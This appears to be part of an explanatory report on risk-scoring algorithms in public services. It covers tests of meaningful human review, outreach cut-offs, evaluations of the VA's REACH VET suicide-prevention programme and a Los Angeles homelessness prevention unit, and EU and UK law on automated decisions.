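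Ben Green, who worked on one of those experiments, argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that many governments require when officials use algorithms, because they cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that these rules also do harm, because they reassure the public, let agencies adopt flawed tools that they could not otherwise defend, and shift responsibility from the people who chose the tool to the frontline worker who failed to correct it. Green would require an agency to show that a tool is suitable, and that its form of oversight works, before using it.

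The child protection trials are evidence against part of this argument. They show that people can add something to a score, and the people in the Colorado trial probably did. Green wants agencies to produce evidence like the Colorado trial, but few have. The trial's conditions were also favourable, because several people discussed each case for about 20 minutes on average, knew what the model left out, and had the allegation in front of them. Haim and Vaithianathan think group discussion makes automation bias less of a concern. A lone reviewer with two minutes per file and the same data as the model has much less to contribute.

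A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this distinction. As Grimon and Mills summarise it, people and AI are more likely to do better together when the person has more information about the task than the algorithm does and knows where that advantage lies. Before buying any software, a service can check whether its reviewers will have facts that the model will not. If nobody can name one, human review will probably add little.

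Another danger is that a score stops affecting decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma in which a tool either has no lasting effect or needs a rule to enforce its use. They suggest a default like Allegheny County's, under which staff would investigate every high-risk report unless the team gave reasons not to. The figures for children with a score of 20 in the Colorado trial give little reason to expect a large benefit from such a default.

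### How to test whether review is real

Under UK data protection law, the question is whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision, but a service can also measure the quality of review for its own purposes. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that having a human checkpoint is not sufficient evidence of safety. Four tests can help a service measure the quality of review, but each is easy to misread.

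The time spent on each case can help detect reviews that did not happen, but it is not useful for ranking the others. Software can usually record how long a reviewer has a file open. If a file takes three minutes to read and most decisions take 20 seconds, reviewers cannot be reading it. Longer times are much weaker evidence that they are, since a reviewer may leave the file open during a phone call. Some quick decisions are also good. In Douglas County, teams spent 12 minutes on an average report but as little as one minute on some, and the few they discussed for under five minutes stood out as clear-cut.

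How often reviewers override a model doesn't show whether they are deciding well. A low override rate can mean that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate can mean careful review or random disagreement. Suppose two offices each review 200 flagged cases, 40 of them serious, and each dismisses 150. Both have an override rate of 75%, but one could have dismissed no serious cases and the other 30.

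| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 75% | 75% |
| Serious cases among the 150 dismissed | 5 | 30 |
| Serious cases among the 50 pursued | 35 | 10 |

Office A's reviewers are very good at recognising false alarms. Office B's reviewers do no better than chance, since a fifth of their cases are serious whether or not they override the score. Both offices have the same override rate, so the difference is visible only in the outcomes.

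Outcomes for dismissed cases have to come from a source that covers everyone, like the hospital records in Colorado, or from a second review of a random sample. Outcomes for pursued cases are harder to interpret, because a successful intervention can make a serious case look harmless afterwards.

**Planted errors.** A service can give reviewers some closed files with deliberately wrong scores and count how many of the errors they notice. It must also include files with correct scores, or a reviewer who disagrees with every score will appear to catch every error. For software that reads financial documents, Lonkar proposes recording whether the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The same categories work for risk scores. The example below uses 20 files with wrong scores and 30 with correct ones.

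| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 12 | 18 |
| Errors accepted | 6 | 2 |
| Errors passed to a colleague | 2 | 0 |
| Correct scores rejected | 2 | 18 |
| Correct scores accepted | 28 | 12 |

Reviewer B caught more errors than Reviewer A but also rejected most of the correct scores, and got 30 of the 50 files right compared with Reviewer A's 40. Reviewer A corrected 60% of the errors, but because the test was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

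Planted errors test only whether reviewers can catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Real mistakes may be subtler, and reviewers who suspect a test may take more care than usual. An accidental fault like Allegheny County's produces real errors, but a service could not responsibly cause one on purpose. A service that plants errors must also make sure that no planted file leads to a letter or a stopped payment.

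Reviewers can record a decision, look at the score and then record a final decision. This shows how often the score changes their minds. If the service later learns the right answers, it can also check whether the changes helped. Suppose reviewers are right in 140 of 200 cases before they see the score. They then correct 18 mistakes but change 8 right decisions to wrong ones, so they finish with 150 right. Reporting only that 26 decisions changed would not show whether the score had helped or done harm.

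Having reviewers answer before they see the score also ensures that they consider each case without it. But people tend to defend a view they have already expressed, as the Douglas County transcripts suggest. If few decisions change once reviewers see the score, it may be useless, or it may have come too late to help. Reviewers in a hurry may also enter a careless first answer because they know they will see the score. DWP's reviewers of benefit advances never see the score, so they cannot defer to it, but they also get no help from it.

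None of these tests shows whether the score improves decisions. To find that out, a service has to hide the score in some randomly chosen cases, as the Colorado researchers did, and compare the results. It would need about 1,250 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 75%. A team that reviews 200 cases a week could collect both groups in about 13 weeks, but it might take much longer to find out which decisions were right.

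## How many people should staff contact, and does the contact help?

Staff who review files can work down a list until their time runs out. A service that invites people to ask for help has less control over who turns up, because some people it invites never reply and others ask without an invitation. It has to decide how far down the list to send invitations, and that depends on more than how many people it can serve.

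### Forty places or ten

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical service that 100 people could use. The people's gains from it would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score ranks everyone perfectly. The service flags some of them by encouraging them to ask for a place. A person asks with a probability of 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 if not. When more people ask than there are places, each person who asked has an equal chance of getting one, which is roughly how first come, first served works.

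If the service flags the top 40%, it can expect 24 requests from the 40 flagged people and 6 from the other 60. Those 30 requests leave 10 places idle in a service with 40, but they swamp a service with 10 places, which has to turn 20 people away. The same arithmetic gives the results for other cut-offs:

| Share flagged | Requests | Average gain of those who ask | Total gain, 40 places | Total gain, 10 places |
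|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 17.8 | 7.1 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 21.0 | 7.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

With 40 places, the best choice is to flag the top 60%, which fills every place and does 24% more good than flagging 40%. With 10 places, the best choice is to flag about 30%, but the average person served then gains only 0.71, compared with 0.70 when 40% are flagged. Flagging any share between 20% and 40% gives nearly the same result with 10 places.

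With 10 places, the serious mistake is to flag nobody. Ten people will ask anyway and fill the service, but they are a random draw from the population, and serving them does 30% less good than flagging the top 30% and letting flagged people compete for the places.

Chan and colleagues prove that the best share to flag is always the larger of two numbers. One is the share that brings in just enough requests to fill the service:

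- share that fills the places = (places ÷ people − 0.1) ÷ 0.5

This gives 60% for 40 places and zero for 10. The other is the share that maximizes the average gain of those who ask. To find it, the service keeps flagging people as long as the next person on the list would gain more than the average person who asks. It should stop at 30%, where the next person would gain 0.70 and the average is 0.71.

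The model counts only the people who get a place. With 10 places, a service that flags 30% turns away 15 people, most of whom asked because the service encouraged them to. If it flags 20%, it turns away 10 and does almost as much good, so a service worried about raising false hopes has good reason to prefer 20%.

The best number of people to flag also depends on who asks unprompted and how staff hand out places. If nobody asks without being flagged, the service should flag just enough people to fill its places. If those who ask unprompted tend to need the service least, it should flag more people so that unprompted requests do not take most of the places. If staff can rank the requests by score before granting any, low-value requests no longer crowd out others, and it may be best to flag everyone. Staff would then have an ordinary ranked review list, but they would have to refuse many more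 requests.

### Larger losses in the sepsis simulation

A poor cut-off did more harm in the simulation of sepsis alerts. Chan and colleagues assumed that one physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift, kept the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, and varied the number of patients the assistant could check from 10 to 100. They compared the best cut-off with fixed ones that flag the top 20% or 40% of patients, as a hospital might choose if it looked only at the model's accuracy. The fixed cut-offs led to up to 40% fewer timely treatments than the best one. A hospital would need about 67% more checks to make up for a 40% loss.

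The losses are larger than in the invented example because few patients develop sepsis in any eight-hour period, and a good model places many of them near the very top of the list. When the assistant could make fewer than about 25 checks, the best cut-off flagged 9 patients with one model and 16 with the other. The fixed cut-offs flagged 40 or 80, so most alerts were for patients at much lower risk. An assistant with time for 100 checks would get only about 40 requests if the hospital flagged the top 20%.

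These figures are less certain than they look, because the best cut-off and the size of the loss both depend on the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, which came from consulting a clinician rather than from measurement. Chan and colleagues also report losses of up to 50% for the fixed cut-offs when the assistant takes the highest scores first. That result is hard to reconcile with their general finding that ranking the requests removes the harm of flagging too many people, so the 40% figure is probably safer to quote.

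### REACH VET, from the list to the conversation

Since 2017, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, has used a programme called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) to find patients at high risk of suicide. Each month, a model scores everyone who has had VHA care in the past two years, more than six million people, and lists the top 0.1% at each medical facility. This is about 6,600 people nationally. At seven facilities examined in GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), the June 2021 lists had 16 to 46 names each.

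No message goes out when a name appears. According to GAO, staff have to take these steps first:

1. A coordinator at the facility opens the list and chooses a clinician for each veteran. For someone already in mental health care, this is their mental health clinician.
2. The coordinator notifies the clinician and records this in the veteran's file, within a week of the name appearing.
3. The clinician reads the file and looks for gaps in care, such as a missed appointment that nobody followed up.
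4. The clinician contacts the veteran, explains that their statistical risk is raised, and discusses what further care might help.
5. The clinician records what happened. Steps 3 to 5 should take no more than another week.

The conversation has no script, and the veteran can decline whatever the clinician offers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025).

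Clinicians took time to adopt the routine. In March 2017, they tried to contact 43% of the listed veterans and reached 32%. By December 2018, they tried to contact 86% and reached 61%. In September 2021, they tried to contact 99%, and 89% of those attempts succeeded, according to slides by McCarthy, an evaluator of the programme, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

Staff have less work than a list of 6,600 names a month suggests, because many of the names are repeats. GAO counted 351,234 listings between February 2017 and June 2021, but only 98,814 different veterans, more than 1,400 of whom appeared over 20 times. On average, each facility had only about 13 new people to contact a month. When a name returns, the clinician decides whether another call is needed.

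Those people were often not the ones a call could help most. Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that most of the listed veterans were already in care and known to staff. VHA's unpublished evaluations found that the model may mainly identify patients who already receive VHA's most intensive mental health care. One facility official thought the programme most helped patients who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental health staff, such as those newly diagnosed with cancer. VHA has proposed combining the risk score with signs that a patient is starting to drop out of treatment, so that the ranking would depend partly on how much a call could help.

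### What the 2021 evaluation found

Veterans often reach the top 0.1% just after a crisis, such as a suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission, and many have fewer crises in the following months whether or not anyone calls them. Simply comparing them before and after listing would therefore make almost any programme look successful. To address this, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, used triple differences, a method that makes three comparisons at once.

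They first measured how each outcome changed from the six months before listing to the six months after. They then subtracted the change among veterans just below the cut-off, between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%, who were not listed. Finally, they ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find the veterans whom the programme would have listed if it had existed, and subtracted the same difference for that period. The results for the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt were as follows, in percentage points:

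| | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme running, 2017–18 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before the programme, 2014–15 | −7 | −3 | −4 |

Attempts in the top group fell by 7 points even when there was no programme, so most of the 10-point fall would probably have happened anyway. The programme's estimated effect is a fall of 2 points, the difference between −6 and −4.

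The study covered 173,313 people. The figures below are adjusted for age and sex, except those for deaths from any cause. The 2 points just given are also unadjusted.

| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect of listing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled outpatient appointments | +0.29 per person | −0.07 to 0.65 |
| Completed outpatient appointments | +0.31 per person | 0.06 to 0.55 |
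| Share of appointments missed | −1 point | −2 to −1 |
| Outpatient mental health visits | +0.72 per person | −0.43 to 1.87 |
| Psychiatric admissions | −0.08 per person | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Days with an emergency visit | −0.03 per person | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Any suicide safety plan on file | −1 point | −2 to 1 |
| New safety plan, if none in the past two years | +8 points | 6 to 10 |
| Documented suicide attempt | −5 points | −6 to −3 |
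| Death by suicide | +0.07 points | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Death from other external causes | +0.01 points | −0.15 to 0.18 |
| Death from any cause | −0.09 points | −0.38 to 0.21 |

Listed veterans kept slightly more appointments, were admitted less often and were more likely to get a first safety plan, which sets out what to do in a crisis. Suicide attempts also fell, which is the most important finding, but the size of the fall is doubtful. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate from 2 points to 5, which is surprising because the groups differed by only about three years in average age and hardly at all in their share of men. The true figure may be closer to 2. Most outcomes other than appointments were also following slightly different trends in the groups before listing, which weakens the comparison. But clinicians who watch a patient more closely may record attempts they would otherwise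 have missed, which would hide part of any benefit.

The study did not find that the programme prevented deaths, but it was too small to show whether it did. Among 30,288 listed veterans for whom the researchers could check causes of death, 84 died by suicide within six months, so a 10% reduction would have meant about nine fewer deaths. McCarthy and colleagues calculate that detecting such a reduction would take at least 430,598 observations, nearly three times as many as they had.

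A later analysis, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, used 266,246 observations and again found no effect. It reports hazard ratios, which compare the death rate with the programme to the rate expected without it; a ratio of 1 means no difference. For suicide, the ratio was 1.18 after six months, 1.25 after a year and 0.92 after two years. The two-year interval runs from 0.68 to 1.24, which is consistent with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. VA's chief technology officer told a House hearing in 2025 that the programme was "reducing suicide attempts", according to Nextgov/FCW. That claim had some support, but there is still no good evidence that the programme saves lives.

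### How much a list of 0.1% can achieve

Even if a programme prevented every suicide among people on this list, the total number of suicides would barely change. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the original model to five months of records from 2018. On average, 179 VHA patients died by suicide in the 30 days after scoring, and only 3.4 of them, about 2%, were in the top 0.1% and so on the list. Listed veterans died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients, but only about one in 1,850 did so within the month.

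The programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some deaths among listed veterans, although the evaluations suggest the effect was small at most. The list also did better at finding suicide attempts and deaths combined than deaths alone. Each month it included 325 of about 2,236 cases, or 15%. One listed veteran in 19 attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, a rate that makes a call from a clinician easier to justify.

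VHA chose the top 0.1% because early research had found a very high suicide rate in that group, not because it matched the number of people clinicians could handle. Chan and colleagues warn about this kind of cut-off, which stays the same whatever the staffing. Clinicians now attempt to contact almost everyone on the list, so some facilities may have room to go further down. A longer list would include more of the people who die by suicide, but they would usually make up a smaller share of it. About 60% of veterans who die by suicide had no VHA care in the previous two years, so no list of this kind can include them.

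Critics have also argued that the original model served women poorly because it left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, which women veterans report more often than men. In the 2021 evaluation, women made up 7.0% of listed veterans and 7.5% of those just below the cut-off. These figures cannot show whether the model overlooked women, because women could be underrepresented in both groups. A proper test would compare the share of women's suicides that occurred among unlisted veterans with the same share for men.

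In June 2025, VA introduced a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, which added both kinds of violence. It uses 650 variables instead of 61, and its developers built it on the records of more than seven million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The laboratory reports that the model finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. These findings are about the ranking and don't show whether calling the people on the new list does more good than calling those on the old one.

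### Calling strangers in Los Angeles

A VHA clinician often calls a patient who already knows them, whereas the staff of Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit usually have to win the trust of someone who has never heard of the programme. The unit looks for people who still have a home but are likely to lose it, including people who share someone else's home and would never receive an eviction notice.

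The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, runs a model on linked county records of health care, benefits, arrests and homelessness services to produce a list of high-risk residents. In *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025) report that the unit checks that people are eligible, and its staff then try to reach them. Those who join get a case manager for four to six months, help with matters such as benefits or a dispute with a landlord, and an average of $6,469 for rent, debts and other needs. The county spends about $12,300 per household, including staff and other running costs, and serves around 700 households a year.

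People enter the programme only through the list, so staff should follow the simplest rule in Chan and colleagues' model and contact just enough people to fill the places. That number depends heavily on how many accept. In the pilot period, from May 2022 to February 2023, 21% of the people referred to outreach enrolled. At that rate, the unit would need about 3,300 referrals to fill 700 places. From February 2023 to September 2024, 35% enrolled. At that rate, the unit would need 2,000 referrals and could stay closer to the top of its list.

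Several changes may explain the improvement. The unit set up a specialist outreach team, so case managers no longer had to fit calls around their existing clients. It also asked county workers to help contact people they already knew. Staff at first called people every three days, then switched to once a week for up to three weeks. They came to think that the frequent calls had made the offer look like a scam.

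### What the 71% difference means

Blackwell and colleagues followed the 1,620 people the unit tried to reach during the pilot. They compared the 335 who enrolled with the 1,285 who did not, adjusting the second group's results for differences in age, ethnicity, health, past homelessness and other recorded facts.

| Within 18 months of referral | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Difference in points | Relative difference |
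|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered interim housing or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | −4.4 | −71% |
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | −4.3 | −14% |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | −4.0 | −43% |
| Arrest leading to a jail booking | 8.1% | 13.9% | −5.8 | −42% |
| Emergency or inpatient hospital visit | 15.2% | 16.6% | −1.4 | −8% |

The headline result, a 71% lower rate of entering interim housing (such as a shelter) or a street outreach programme, is based on small numbers. About 6 of the 335 enrolled people entered one, compared with about 21 expected from the adjusted rate. The gap was almost the same in percentage points for the unit's main measure of success, any record of homelessness. This gap was not statistically significant, and it was much smaller in relative terms because far more people had such a record. A rough calculation that ignores the adjustment puts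 it between a fall of 10 percentage points and a rise of 1.

If the programme truly reduced homelessness by 4.3 percentage points, the county would be spending about $286,000 for each household it kept from becoming homeless within 18 months. The real figure could be much lower or higher, and the programme may bring other benefits. Nearly three quarters of the enrolled people had no record of homelessness, and at least 69% would probably have had none without the programme, so most of the money goes to households that would have avoided homelessness anyway.

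Selection may explain part of the difference, because the people who enrolled were not a random sample of those staff tried to reach. Women made up 65% of the enrolled group and 46% of the others. Enrolled people were also more likely to have earnings and less likely to have been in jail or in a mental health crisis during the previous five years. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for what the records leave out. For example, someone in the middle of an eviction may be hard to reach by phone and also very likely to become homeless. The researchers suspect that the differences in arrests and crisis care partly reflect initial differences between the groups.

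The way the study sorted people may have widened the gap further. The unit accepts only people who still have housing, and people counted as "not enrolled" if staff contacted them and found them ineligible. Someone who lost their home before staff reached them would therefore probably have been in the comparison group, where their homelessness would have made the programme look better.

A second analysis gives some evidence that the effect is real. During the pilot, managers assigned people to case managers more or less at random, apart from matching by household type and language. Some case managers were much better at enrolling people. Being assigned to one whose enrolment rate was 13 percentage points higher raised a person's chance of enrolling by about 13 percentage points and lowered their chance of entering interim housing or street outreach by 1.8 percentage points. Selection cannot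 easily explain this, because people did not choose their case manager.

However, the estimate is too large to come from enrolment alone. If 13 extra enrolments per 100 people prevented 1.8 entries, each enrolment would have cut a person's risk by about 14 percentage points, but the average risk was only around 5%. Chance may have inflated the result, or the case managers who enrolled more people may also have given them better help after enrolment. Blackwell and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and do not treat the figure as the effect of enrolling.

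A randomised trial that began in February 2023 should give a much better answer. The unit has more high-risk people on its list than it can serve, so it draws names at random for outreach and compares them with others it does not contact. The trial has to be large because most people who are offered help do not enrol. If enrolling lowered the risk of homelessness by 10 percentage points and 35% of those selected for outreach enrolled, the two groups would differ by only 3.5 points. The researchers therefore want about 1,000 enrolled participants and expected to reach that number in mid-2025. They must then follow everyone for 18 months, so results are not due until 2027.

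## When does a score count as an automated decision in law?

In Europe, a service that scores people falls under data protection law because it uses their personal data. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that no person takes part in. The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in 2026 it replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Neither rule mentions ranked lists, so a service has to work out whether its score's effect on people counts as a decision, and whether staff play a real part in it.

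### The parts of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. It applies only if all of these are true:

- there is a decision about a person
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include profiling
- the decision has a legal effect on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way

Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. Calculating a person's risk score is nearly always profiling, but profiling alone is not enough for Article 22 to apply. For example, a city that scored 30,000 benefit recipients and deleted the scores unread would have profiled them all without making a decision about any of them.

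Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The word "solely" in Article 22 is harder to apply. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee routinely apply scores without influencing the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

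Article 22 permits solely automated decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information. A benefits office will usually need to rely on legislation instead, because people who depend on the money can hardly feel free to refuse consent.

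A shortage of reviewers can help an organisation justify automated decisions under the contract exception. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have to sift out the irrelevant ones automatically. This argument is less useful to a welfare office with the same backlog, because the office would still need legislation authorising automated decisions.

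### When the score itself is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to meet future payments. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

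The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but the rules on automated decisions would not have required it to tell her. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation whether or not anyone invokes it.

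The judgment makes it risky to call a system decision support just because a person signs off the result. The Court gave no figure for how closely decisions must follow a score. The rate of agreement is a poor measure of reliance, since careful reviewers will often agree with an accurate model. A better test is whether staff decide differently when they cannot see the score. In the Colorado child protection trial, decisions hardly followed the score, so those teams would probably not count as drawing strongly on it.

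The judgment's reach beyond credit agencies is also unclear. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the Court's ruling refers to contracts. A welfare office that calculates its own scores is responsible for both the score and the decision, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise in the same form. A court could reasonably consider only whether the office's staff have a meaningful part in each decision. It could also apply the "draws strongly" test by analogy, and a cautious service should assume that it might.

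### Uber's blocked drivers

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for a system of the fifth design, in which the score or flag triggers the action. According to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, Uber closed the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

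A human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final judgment.

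The authority's finding covers both temporary and permanent blocks, so a service cannot assume that a measure is insignificant just because staff can reverse it later. Uber could have used the same fraud signals to build a ranked review list and had staff examine each case before blocking anyone. That would have required more reviewers and left some real fraudsters active for longer. The fine is a weak guide to what other services risk, because it also covers the failure to inform drivers, and a court may reduce or cancel it.

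### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would state that an organisation may make automated decisions only in the same three situations, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. As written, both versions allow the same decisions, but courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so the change could matter in a close case.

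The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception. At present, a lender with enough staff to read every application would struggle to show that it needs automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have moved back towards the present wording. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again refers to a person's right not to be subject to such decisions. The looser contract test has proved more durable. A recital in the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to keep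 the point that an organisation may automate a decision a human could also take. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive.

The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). None of this is law, so the current Article 22 still applies in full.

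### How the AI Act treats triage

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, regulates systems by their use. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system "high-risk", including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, granting or reclaiming those benefits, assessing creditworthiness, setting priorities for emergency services, and triaging emergency patients.

Many ranked lists are borderline cases under the categories in the Act's annex. The annex clearly covers a model that ranks patients in an emergency department, but it may not cover a monthly list of patients for a nurse to call. A score that selects benefit claims for checking probably counts if staff use it to reclaim money. The annex does not name child protection hotlines, and the Act's preamble excludes the administrative work of tax authorities from the law-enforcement category.

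Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares the ground for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so most of the lists described so far do not qualify, even if putting files in order could be seen as preparation for a human assessment. A model that sorted files by page count could qualify, but not one that sorted them by the claimant's estimated risk of fraud.

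Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. These organisations must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

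These duties apply even if a person makes every decision, so the Act covers decision support that Article 22 does not. But the Act does not generally require a person to review each case before the system acts. An agency whose staff watch a dashboard and can halt the system could meet Article 14 but still break Article 22 if the system stops someone's benefit without lawful grounds.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The Council adopted that amendment on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

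### The UK rules since February 2026

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A defines the decisions they cover. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, Article 22C sets out safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

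The UK definition resembles the EU's, but the UK restricts fewer of these decisions. An EU organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it can make a significant decision automatically. For most data, a UK organisation can generally make one without meaningful human involvement if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

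The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the old guidance stays available until the regulator finishes the new version, and a statutory code of practice will follow. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) reports that the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November, so the draft remains the best indication of how the regulator reads the law.

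The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A machine that only applies a simple rule set by a person makes no decision of its own, as when a shop's till rejects a type of card the shop does not take. A service would be unwise to treat a score cut-off the same way, because although a manager chose the cut-off, the score comes from an evaluation of the person.

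For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to do all of the following, for every decision about a person:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account

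Spot checks are therefore not enough. If a service stops payments to 200 people and staff check 20 of the cases first, the other 180 decisions are still solely automated. A person also has to be involved before the service applies the decision. An appeals officer who restores a payment a month later provides a safeguard, but does not turn the original stop into a human decision. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because it happens before the system deals with anyone's case.

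The ICO contrasts this with an employer whose clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness. If the human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the decision has meaningful human involvement. A ranked review list works the same way for the people near the top.

### Triage in a hospital

ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, contains the example that matters most for ranked lists. A hospital's system analyses incoming patients' symptoms, medical history and demographic details, places each patient in an urgency category, and triages them on that basis. The ICO classes the prediction as profiling. If the hospital uses it to triage patients without meaningful human involvement, that is automated decision-making.

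In an ordinary emergency department, everyone who stays eventually sees a doctor, so the system determines only who waits and for how long. The example implies that the order of a queue can be a significant decision by itself. This makes sense for a hospital, where people can die waiting, but the ICO does not explain how harmful a delay has to be to count as significant. Its list of effects to consider includes access to medical treatment, money, work, housing and essential services.

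The restriction on sensitive data, which includes health records, would also apply. The hospital could rely on the patient's explicit consent, or show that the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. The last two grounds also need a condition of substantial public interest. Someone who arrives unconscious cannot consent, so the hospital would probably need legislation. It would be simpler to have a nurse assess each patient, with the power to change the category before the order takes effect.

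A milder case is DWP's model for finding urgent messages from benefit claimants. A short delay to a message about a change of address is not significant, but the ICO warns that a decision with little effect on most people can seriously affect someone at risk. It advises services that cannot confidently tell these groups apart to apply the safeguards to everyone. DWP cannot know which low-ranked messages are about emergencies, since that is what the model is meant to predict. On a strict reading, the safeguards might then cover every message the model ranks, unless staff look at each one in time. The draft does not address such a case.

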